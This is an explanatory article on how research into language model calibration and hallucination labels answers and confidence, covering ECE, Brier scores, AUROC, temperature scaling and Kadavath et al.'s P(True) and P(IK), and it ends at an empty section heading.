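# How studies of calibration and hallucination classify language model outputs, and what the classifications lose

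## What it means to classify a language model's answer

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Their answers read fluently whether or not they are true, so fluency is a poor guide to reliability. Many studies try to measure how often models are wrong and whether there are warning signs when they are. Two of the main subjects of this research are calibration, which is how closely a model's apparent confidence matches how often it is right, and hallucination, which is roughly the production of false or unsupported statements, though definitions differ considerably.

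Before a study of calibration or hallucination can count anything, somebody has to label each answer, for example as right, wrong, or an admission of ignorance. This labeling limits what the study can find, because every later calculation treats answers with the same label as identical.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide for researchers, gives an example in which the text so far is "The study found that". A model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens.

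Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, tends to produce dull, repetitive text. Most systems therefore sample the next token at random, choosing more probable tokens more often, so the same question can get different answers.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. Suppose someone asks for the largest lake in Sweden, and a model gives a probability of 70% to Vänern, the correct answer, 20% to Vättern and 10% to Mälaren. The numbers are invented, and each name counts as one token for simplicity. At temperature 1, the software samples from these probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T above 0, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With T = 0.5, Vänern's probability rises to about 91%. With T = 2, it falls to about 52%, and Mälaren's rises to about 20%. Temperature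 0 means greedy decoding.

In theory, greedy decoding returns the same answer to a prompt every time, but in commercial services the answer often varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this variation mainly to server load. The server handles requests in batches whose size changes with load, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum.

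Some newer models don't let users set the temperature. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an error message that rejects the setting, and according to OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it. A researcher can still ask such a model the same question ten times, but can't choose how much the answers will vary or exactly repeat an older experiment that fixed the temperature.

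### Right or wrong

A correctness label is the verdict, usually right or wrong, that a grader (a person or a program) gives an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes the two common kinds of program. The older kind compares the text of the two answers, and in its strictest form, exact match, accepts only the reference wording. It needs little computation but handles paraphrase badly. For example, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" name the same man but don't match. The newer kind is a second language model that reads the question, the answer and the reference, then judges the answer. It handles paraphrase better but may have biases of its own.

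A label of "correct" or "incorrect" applies to a single answer, which matters when answers are sampled. In the lake example, the model is right about seven times in ten at temperature 1, so one sample is weak evidence of how it handles the question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, therefore also score each question by the share of its temperature-1 samples that are correct. A question can score 0.7 and still yield an answer labelled "incorrect", with both records accurate.

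### Where confidence comes from

In this literature, confidence is any number or phrase that researchers treat as an estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. The definition doesn't require the model to feel certain. The number usually comes from one of three sources.

One is the token probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.36. Long answers score badly because they contain more factors, so many studies, including *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), take the geometric mean instead, which is 0.6 for the same two tokens. Both numbers describe a particular wording, so "Vänern" and "Lake Vänern" split the probability between them although either would be right. Companies also don't always release the probabilities. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*,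 another thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support them, though one participant got some from GPT-5.1.

Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence, either as a percentage or in a phrase such as "fairly sure". This verbalized confidence requires no access to the model's internals, but it is less clear whether it can be trusted. Citing work from 2023, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that in models tuned on human feedback, the stated number can be better calibrated than the token probabilities, because the tuning may make those probabilities less reliable. It adds that prompting alone doesn't consistently remove overconfidence.

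The last of the three is agreement between samples. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the simplest version, in which the score is 0.6 if the most frequent of ten sampled answers appears six times. This method also needs only the text. It assumes that answers which recur are more likely to be right, which is the hypothesis named in the title of *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025). They often are, but a model that has learned a false fact in training can repeat it in all ten answers.

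The boundaries between these sources are loose. Kadavath and colleagues measure P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct, by asking the model whether the answer is correct and reading the token probabilities for its reply. Kang and colleagues also count a fourth source, the model's internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes to produce a token.

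### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Once every answer has a confidence and a correctness label, a researcher can compare the two columns. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. Take ten answers that each carry 80% confidence: if eight are correct, the confidence is calibrated, and if five are, it is too high. (The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils such gaps down to one number.)

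A model that gets 60% of questions right and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check. That requires discrimination, meaning that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. For example, if two correct answers have confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones have 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer has higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

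AUROC depends only on how the confidences rank the answers. If all four confidences are divided by ten, it stays at 0.75, even though one correct answer now has a confidence of only 9%. The Brier score does change. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and lower is better. The original four answers score (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.175. After the division by ten, they score about 0.43, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Because the Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, a poor score alone doesn't show which of them is poor.

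These measures also make it possible to compare the sources of confidence, and no source is best on every task. Kang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 mathematical word problems. On trivia, verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.82 for a score based on agreement (Eccentricity) and 0.79 for one based on token probabilities (MARS). On the word problems, verbalized confidence fell to 0.65, behind agreement at 0.75 and token probabilities at 0.74. A confidence of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its source, and the ranking may be different again for newer models.

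### Missing knowledge and open questions

A language model can spread its probability over several answers for two different reasons. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with prompts about a Swedish lake. The prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in" has few reasonable continuations, so a model that splits its probability among several countries lacks knowledge. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more training data or a better model can reduce it. The prompt "Vänern is" has many good continuations, and even a perfect model would be uncertain which one comes next. This uncertainty is called aleatoric because it comes from the task.

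Confidence scores that measure how much a model's answers vary confuse uncertainty from missing knowledge with uncertainty from a question that has several correct answers. A model asked ten times to name a lake in Sweden may name eight different ones, all correct, and its agreement score would be at most 0.3. Researchers mostly avoid the problem by choosing questions with a single answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) does this, but acknowledges that some ambiguity probably remains and that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate fully.

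Ahdritz and colleagues tried to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in ordinary text, using a larger model as a proxy for the truth. They called a small model's uncertainty about the next token epistemic if a much larger model from the same family was confident, and aleatoric if the larger model was also uncertain. Simple classifiers that read only the small model's activations could predict the large model's confidence with an AUROC above 0.9, so the activations of those models, mostly from 2023, contained some information about the difference. The labels are rough, as the researchers acknowledge, because both models can lack the same knowledge, and the method then labels the resulting uncertainty aleatoric.

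Papers disagree about the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric." *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split too crude for language models. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) keeps both terms but redefines them, calling a wrong answer "epistemic" if the model argued for it confidently and "aleatoric" if it hedged. On the usual definitions, a hedged mistake about which country Vänern is in would be epistemic.

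### What a label loses

A classification scheme loses information when it gives one label to two answers that a user or developer has reason to treat differently. Suppose one model answers the lake question with "Vättern" and another with "I'm not sure, maybe Vättern." A grader may well mark both incorrect, though a sensible user would look up the second answer and might well act on the first. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that the two carry different risks, because the first gives the reader no cue to check it.

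An accurate label can still lose information. "Incorrect" is accurate for both "Vättern" and "maybe Vättern", but it doesn't record the hedge in the second answer. More accurate grading would not recover that hedge, though it would fix mistakes such as rejecting the correct answer "Lake Vänern".

Correct answers can hide differences too. If one model gives Vänern a probability of 95% and another gives it 10% but happens to sample it, both answers are labeled "correct", though a developer would hardly rely on the second model. Confidence scores have the same weakness. An agreement score of 0.3 may occur because the model doesn't know the answer or because the question has many good answers. More data or a search tool can help with the first problem but not the second.

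Every label discards some information about an answer, if only its wording. Whether the loss is a problem depends on how the label is used and whether the person using it still has the answer. Labels of right and wrong are enough to choose the more accurate of two models that never hedge, but a hospital that wants to know which answers a clinician should check needs more than that. Researchers who keep the answers can sort them again under another scheme, while a reader who has only the final percentage has to rely on the original labels.

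Eight schemes differ in what they classify and how. Guo and colleagues (2017) sort a classifier's predictions into bins by confidence. Kadavath and colleagues sort answers with P(True), and questions with P(IK), a model's predicted chance of answering correctly before it has seen any answer. Lin and colleagues (2022) sort answers by the confidence that the model states in words, while Xiong and colleagues (2024) use confidence obtained from prompts and from repeated sampling. Ji and colleagues (2023) sort errors by whether the output contradicts its source or adds something that the source can't confirm. Semantic entropy measures how far the meanings of a group of samples diverge. A three-way count sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, which gives refusals a separate category. Kim and colleagues sort errors by asking the question again in other words, and attach the resulting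 label to the question.

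## How Guo et al. sort confidence into bins

Researchers took their main definition of language model calibration, and their most common measure of it, from work on classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "fox". *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the probability that image and document classifiers gave to their chosen class matched how often that choice was right. Most of the networks were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident, and adjusting a single number corrected much of the miscalibration.

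### From a definition to a number

A neural network classifier computes a score, called a logit, for every class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, Ŷ, and its probability is the confidence, P̂. If Y is the true class, perfect calibration means that

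P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

In words, of all the inputs that get a confidence of p, the classifier gets a share p right.

No finite test can check this equation directly. A test set may contain only one image with a confidence of exactly 0.8137, and the prediction for that image is simply right or wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore pool predictions with similar confidence. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width, and for each bin Bₘ they calculate its accuracy and its average confidence:

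acc(Bₘ) = correct predictions in Bₘ / all predictions in Bₘ

conf(Bₘ) = sum of the confidences in Bₘ / all predictions in Bₘ

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one bar per bin. For a calibrated classifier the bars end on the diagonal, and bars that stop below it mean overconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains, so a dramatic gap may come from a handful of images. The expected calibration error (ECE) allows for this by weighting each gap by the bin's share of all n predictions:

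ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other 40 fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

### Overconfident networks

Guo and colleagues calculated ECE with 15 bins for networks trained on six image datasets and four document datasets. Their best-known comparison uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small color photographs in 100 classes. A 110-layer ResNet, then a modern design, had an ECE of 16.53%, while LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an ECE of 4.85%. The ResNet was more accurate, at 72% against LeNet's 55%, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. If confidence exceeded accuracy in every bin, the ResNet's average confidence was about 89%.

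On most of the datasets, ECE was between 4% and 10%. It was below 1% for house numbers and for Reuters news articles, where the networks made very few mistakes. A network that is nearly always right and nearly always confident has little room for a gap between confidence and accuracy, so the lower ECE doesn't necessarily mean better calibration.

One explanation for the overconfidence is that training minimizes the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A network that already classifies almost all its training images correctly can still reduce this loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the log loss on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. ECE also rose with the depth and width of the networks, although Guo and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation.

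### Temperature scaling

The correction that worked best overall, temperature scaling, has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, then leave its weights alone.
2. Run it on labeled examples that it didn't see in training (5,000 images in the case of CIFAR-100) and keep the logits.
3. Divide all the logits by a number T, apply the softmax and calculate the log loss. Search for the T that makes this loss as small as possible.
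4. Divide the logits by that same T for every new input.

Suppose the logits for an image are 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox". The softmax gives "cat" a probability of 84%. Dividing the logits by T = 2 gives 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probability of "cat" falls to 63%. The sampling temperature of a language model uses the same arithmetic, but Guo et al. fit T to labeled data and don't sample from the resulting probabilities.

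Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order. "Cat" still has the highest probability, so the prediction and its correctness label stay the same, and accuracy doesn't change.

For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. More elaborate methods often did worse. Histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin, reduced the ECE to 2.66% but raised the error rate from 28% to 35%, because it can change which class has the highest probability. Matrix scaling multiplies the logits by a 100 × 100 table of weights. With only 5,000 images to fit those 10,000 weights, it raised the ECE to 25.49%.

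Mattei and Loureiro (2026) later gave part of this result a theoretical basis in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. They prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes a prediction, so a more flexible correction must either be nonlinear or change some answers. They also show that step 3 has a single best T as long as the network makes at least one mistake on the labeled examples. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the procedure pushes every confidence towards 100%, which is a real risk when there are few labeled examples.

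A single T moves every confidence in the same direction, so it can't repair a model that is overconfident about birds and underconfident about cars. It works well when the main fault is the overall level of confidence, and there is some evidence that this is common. In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) chose T so that average confidence equaled accuracy, without using the log loss. Across eight pairings of image network and dataset, their temperatures and calibration errors were close to those from temperature scaling. For a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the two methods cut the ECE from 14% to 2.2% and 2.6%. Researchers have also applied the idea to language models. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, used a temperature correction on a fine-tuned chat model.

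### Newer architectures

The 2017 results suggested that larger, more accurate networks would be worse calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) on 180 image models from 16 families and found no such general trend. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which unlike ResNets don't use convolutional layers, were among the most accurate and best calibrated models. They remained better calibrated than older designs after temperature scaling.

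Within most families, larger models had a somewhat higher ECE on ordinary test images but were usually better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones. The amount of training data mattered even less than size. In one family, a 300-fold increase in pretraining images had no consistent effect. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture is the main cause of the differences in calibration, though they didn't isolate which aspect of it matters. The 16.53% therefore describes a particular network from the mid-2010s and isn't good evidence about neural networks in general.

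They also found that, in one family of temperature-scaled models, the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated than the others depending on the number of bins in the ECE calculation.

### What the bins hide

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets half of them right. Model A gives 50% confidence every time. Model B gives 90% on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 10% on the other 50, of which it gets 5 right. Confidence matches accuracy in every bin, so both have an ECE of 0.

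| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A user who checks only Model B's low-confidence answers will catch 45 of its 50 mistakes. ECE can't distinguish the two models because it doesn't measure discrimination. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges a version of this problem, in which a very accurate model that is always highly confident gets a deceptively low ECE. It still reports ECE because it is easy to interpret and earlier work used it.

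Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel inside a bin. If a model gives 50 answers at 82% confidence, of which 49 are right, and 50 at 98%, of which 41 are right, the higher-confidence answers are wrong nine times as often. If the bins are 0.2 wide, all 100 answers fall in the top one, where average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is 0. If the bins are 0.1 wide, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.16 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.16.

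Narrower bins mix fewer different confidences, but they also hold fewer answers, so chance creates larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 80% confidence, it gets exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and the average gap is about 0.10. With 1,000 answers, the average gap is about 0.01. The usual ECE counts all such gaps as miscalibration. This is why *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found the upward bias to be most severe for perfectly calibrated models, whose true error is zero, so any chance gap raises the estimate. Pooling different confidences can only lower the ECE, while small samples tend to raise it, and the final number doesn't show which effect was larger.

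Even with unlimited data, ECE would lose some information because it uses only the probability of the top class. If one classifier gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, and another gives "cat" 60% and spreads the rest evenly over 99 other classes, ECE treats them the same, although only the first has narrowed the answer down to two. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) proposes a measure that bins the probabilities of each class separately and averages the errors. With 100 classes, though, many of the bins will hold mostly tiny probabilities.

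The absolute value in the ECE formula removes the direction of the error, so the score doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A bin with 80% confidence and 70% accuracy adds as much to the ECE as a bin of the same size with 80% confidence and 90% accuracy. A hospital that uses confidence to decide which diagnoses a doctor should check would much prefer the underconfident model, which wastes some of the doctor's time but lets fewer mistakes through. The reliability diagram shows the direction, so a paper can easily avoid this loss by including the diagram.

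Differences between groups of questions are harder to recover. Suppose a model answers 50 geography questions and 50 medical questions, each at 80% confidence. It gets all 50 geography questions right but only 30 of the medical ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is 0, but its confidence is 20 points too low for geography and 20 points too high for medicine. Calculating ECE separately for each subject would reveal this, but that requires a record of each question's subject and enough questions in each subject.

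### Repairs and what they cost

One fix is to use equal-mass bins, whose edges are placed so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. Classifiers often give most of their predictions a confidence near 100%, so bins of equal width may put nearly everything in the top bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* found that equal-mass bins gave more accurate estimates of the true calibration error, and *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that they are less sensitive to the number of bins. But researchers still have to choose that number, and the edges differ between models, which makes their diagrams harder to compare bin by bin.

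Another option is a kernel estimator, which uses no bins. It calculates the accuracy at, say, 82% confidence as a weighted average over all the predictions, in which those closest to 82% count most. This avoids sudden jumps when a prediction crosses a bin edge. But the researcher has to choose how quickly the weights fall off, and a wide kernel blurs 82% and 98% together just as a wide bin does. *Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration* (2020) warns that the result depends heavily on the choice of kernel and that the numerical integration adds some error.

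A related method adds random noise to the logits before measuring calibration, which smooths the estimate. According to the error bound in *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024), halving the width of the noise requires about twice as many predictions for the same precision. Smoothing can also take a lot of memory. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) had to cut the test data to 5,000 points to fit the computation of one smoothed measure, SmoothECE, in memory. In ordinary cases, smoothing may change little. In *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026), a smoothed diagram mostly agreed with the binned one.

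A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score and the log loss are both proper, and neither needs bins. The model whose confidence is backwards has a Brier score of 0.109, worse than the 0.09 it would get by reporting 90% confidence every time.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends measuring calibration with the part of a proper score that reflects it. The Brier score equals the squared calibration gap plus the variance of the outcomes minus a term for how far accuracy differs between confidence levels. For Model A this gives 0 + 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, and for Model B 0 + 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. These terms are easy to compute here because each model uses only one or two confidence levels. When every prediction has its own confidence, estimating them again requires choosing how to group or smooth the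 predictions. The variance term also depends on how hard the questions are, so comparing total Brier scores from different test sets can mislead.

I don't expect any single number to be enough to judge calibration, and recent papers often report several. For example, *CALIBER* (2026), which studies the confidence that language models state before and after reasoning, reports both ECE, using the 2017 formula, and the Brier score.

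### From classes to free text

The definition carries over easily to multiple-choice questions, where A, B, C and D serve as the classes. Free text has no fixed list of classes. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that may name the French capital with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10%. The most probable text has a confidence of 50%, but the model puts 90% on the answer being Paris. If the model is right on 90% of such questions, an ECE based on the probability of the text would be 0.4, entirely because the probability is split among different wordings.

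Correctness is also hard to label. A paragraph with six true statements and two false ones has no obvious label, and calling it "incorrect" would treat it like a paragraph with eight false ones. One solution is to use a graded quality score instead. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a rank-calibration error that tests whether outputs with higher uncertainty score lower on such a scale. This measure no longer requires 80% confidence to mean 80% correct.

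Nakkiran and colleagues limited that claim to questions with short answers. They sampled many replies to each question, used another language model to group those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models trained further to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

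Their explanation starts from the training objective. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions but answers only 60% of them correctly. It could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of its favored answers to those questions, and training should produce such an easy improvement. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can predict its answer before it starts writing, which is plausible for a short answer like "Paris" and much less so for the result of a long calculation. They have proved only parts of this argument, but the experiments fit it.

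*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) defines calibration for longer text without using correctness labels. The definition is based on the surprise of each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. The average surprise over human text is the model's log loss, and the average over the model's own output is its entropy. A model is entropy-calibrated if the two are equal. If entropy is too high, the output tends to become incoherent, and if it is too low, the output tends to repeat itself.

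They tested 19 base models with roughly 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, stories and computer code. Entropy was generally too high and rose as the output grew longer, apparently because an odd token early on leads to odder ones later. Larger models were only slightly better on ordinary text. The error shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, and even at −0.10, a tenfold reduction would take ten billion times as much data. For code the exponent was about −0.3, so the same reduction would take about 2,000 times as much. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

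Lowering the sampling temperature reduces the entropy but raises the log loss, so the model covers less of the variety in human writing. Instruction tuning has the same side effect. Cao and colleagues prove that a theoretically efficient procedure could calibrate entropy without raising the log loss, given accurate predictions of how uncertain the rest of a text will be after each possible next token, but the procedure is too slow to use in practice. Entropy calibration also doesn't measure whether confidence matches accuracy, as the 2017 definition does, so a model can match the entropy of human text and still write false sentences.

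The effect of temperature (T) is less predictable in free text. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising a classifier's T always spreads the probabilities more evenly, unless they are already equal. Language models apply T to one token at a time, so raising it can lower the entropy of the whole text. In their toy example, a model writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with a probability of 51%. After a 1, the second token is close to 50/50, and after a 0 it is 99% certain. Raising T from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the first token 0 more often, which makes the second token less uncertain on average. The total entropy falls slightly, from about 1.077 to 1.067. Nobody has shown how often this happens in real language models.

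Many common tests of language models still have short answers and clear correctness labels, so developers could already report calibration on them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked for calibration figures in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found none, although they say they may have missed isolated cases.

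## How Kadavath et al. label what a model knows

Free text has no fixed list of classes, but the question of whether an answer is true has only two possible replies. Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built their 2022 study on this idea. They tested language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and used two kinds of label: "True" or "False" for a proposed answer, and "I know" or "I don't know" for a question. The model has to predict the second label before answering.

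### From lettered options to "True" or "False"

The study starts with ordinary multiple-choice questions. The prompt lists the options as (A), (B) and (C), and the model replies with a letter, so its probability doesn't split among different wordings of the same answer. In this format, the largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of tests. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full. Calibration usually improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few solved examples.

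A model can do well at multiple choice just by ranking the options against each other. To find out whether it could judge an option on its own, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above" in MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Accuracy and calibration got much worse. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and 20 solved examples didn't help.

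Asking about one option at a time worked better. For each question, the researchers took the correct option and a random wrong one, and asked the model whether each was (A) True or (B) False. The largest model was well calibrated on this task too, except when the probabilities it gave were near 0% or 100%, where it was overconfident.

These results are for base models. Kadavath et al. also ran a quick experiment on chat models they had trained with human feedback, and the calibration of these models looked very poor. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it on three different tests. With two options, this lowers a confidence of 95% to about 76%. The same temperature worked for all three tests, which suggests that the chat training had mostly inflated the overall level of confidence. Kadavath et al. warn that heavier training of this kind might damage calibration in ways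 that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

### P(True): judging a proposed answer

To get P(True) for a free-text answer, the researchers

1. sample an answer at temperature 1,
2. put the question and the answer into a new prompt, which asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False, and
3. read off the probability of "(A)".

The correctness label comes from a separate grader, which for computer code runs tests.

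Models are worse at judging their own answers than options from a test. A sampled answer is usually one that the model already rates as plausible. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. In a prompt with only a few fixed examples, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. Nearly all the largest model's arithmetic answers got a P(True) above 50%, including the wrong ones. With 20 solved examples from the same test in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated.

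In another version, the prompt also shows five sampled answers to the same question. For example, a model asked to name the third president of the United States might produce James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. The prompt lists all five as "brainstormed ideas" and then asks whether James Monroe is correct. Showing these samples helped considerably on trivia, arithmetic and LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage. It helped less on code and mathematical word problems, which need longer answers.

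The five samples also change what P(True) measures. Disagreement among them can affect the model's output, so the number probably combines a judgment of one answer with agreement between several. P(True) can therefore measure rather different things in different papers.

Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues interpret the growth as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. Good (low) Brier scores are weaker evidence that the small models can check their answers, because these models got almost every programming problem wrong and could score well by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

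### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(True) is a model's judgment of a given answer, whereas P(IK) is a prediction from the question alone, which the models had to be trained to make. For every training question, the researchers sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 and graded them. For each answer, they made a training example that contained only the question, labeled "I know" if the answer was correct and "I don't know" if it was wrong. If 20 answers were correct, the question appeared 20 times with "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".

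They fine-tuned the model, with an additional output for P(IK), to predict these labels. If the model predicts a probability p of "I know" for this question, its loss is

−20 log p − 10 log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 20/30. Training therefore pushes P(IK) towards the share of correct samples. The researchers also tried a version in which the model wrote its confidence as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains and they set it aside.

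Kadavath et al. trained one version of the largest model on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, and another on a mix of trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python programming. They did not train either version on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
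|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained version was very good at ranking arithmetic problems by how likely it was to solve them, but its probabilities didn't match how often it solved them. Its Brier score on these problems was over four times that of the version trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA it gave low P(IK) to everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always assigning 50%.

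P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions came without any reference material. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Hints for word problems also raised P(IK), and longer hints raised it more. Misleading hints partly fooled the model, while hints from a different problem lowered P(IK).

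### What a cut at one half removes

Kadavath et al. used each question's share of correct samples in training, but discarded it in much of their evaluation. AUROC requires two groups, so they labeled a question "I know" if more than half of its samples were correct and "I don't know" otherwise. Few GSM8K problems met that threshold, so they lowered it to 0.25 for some of the GSM8K charts.

| Correct samples out of 30 | Share | Label with a cut at 0.5 | Label with a cut at 0.25 |
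|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.00 | I know | I know |
| 16 | 0.53 | I know | I know |
| 15 | 0.50 | I don't know | I know |
| 8 | 0.27 | I don't know | I know |
| 7 | 0.23 | I don't know | I don't know |

Both questions count as "I know", but a user who asks once will almost certainly get a correct answer to the question in the top row and will get a wrong answer to the one below it nearly half the time. Ranking the question with 30 correct samples above the one with 16 doesn't raise a model's AUROC. Ranking a question with 15 above one with 16 lowers it, even though a difference of one sample could easily be chance.

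The Brier scores for P(IK) use the same cut, so they favor predictions more extreme than the true share of correct samples. The training loss, by contrast, is lowest when the prediction equals that share. Suppose a model predicts 0.53, the true share, for the question with 16 correct samples. Because the label is "I know", the outcome counts as 1, and the prediction gets a penalty of (1 − 0.53)², or about 0.22. A prediction of 100% would get no penalty.

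An appendix on programming problems uses a much more lenient threshold. A problem counts as "correct" if there is a more than 50% chance that at least one of ten attempts produces a working program, which requires only about 7% of individual attempts to work.

This loss was avoidable, since the researchers had the shares and plotted them in several charts. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) samples 20 answers to each question and keeps all 21 possible shares in its analysis. By contrast, *AwarenessBench* (2026) asks the model, in a separate conversation, whether it could have answered a question correctly, and accepts only "Yes" or "No". It then counts how often that reply matches the result. A model that always replies "Yes" gets the same score on this measure as on the questions themselves, so its score doesn't measure self-knowledge.

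### What "I know" leaves out

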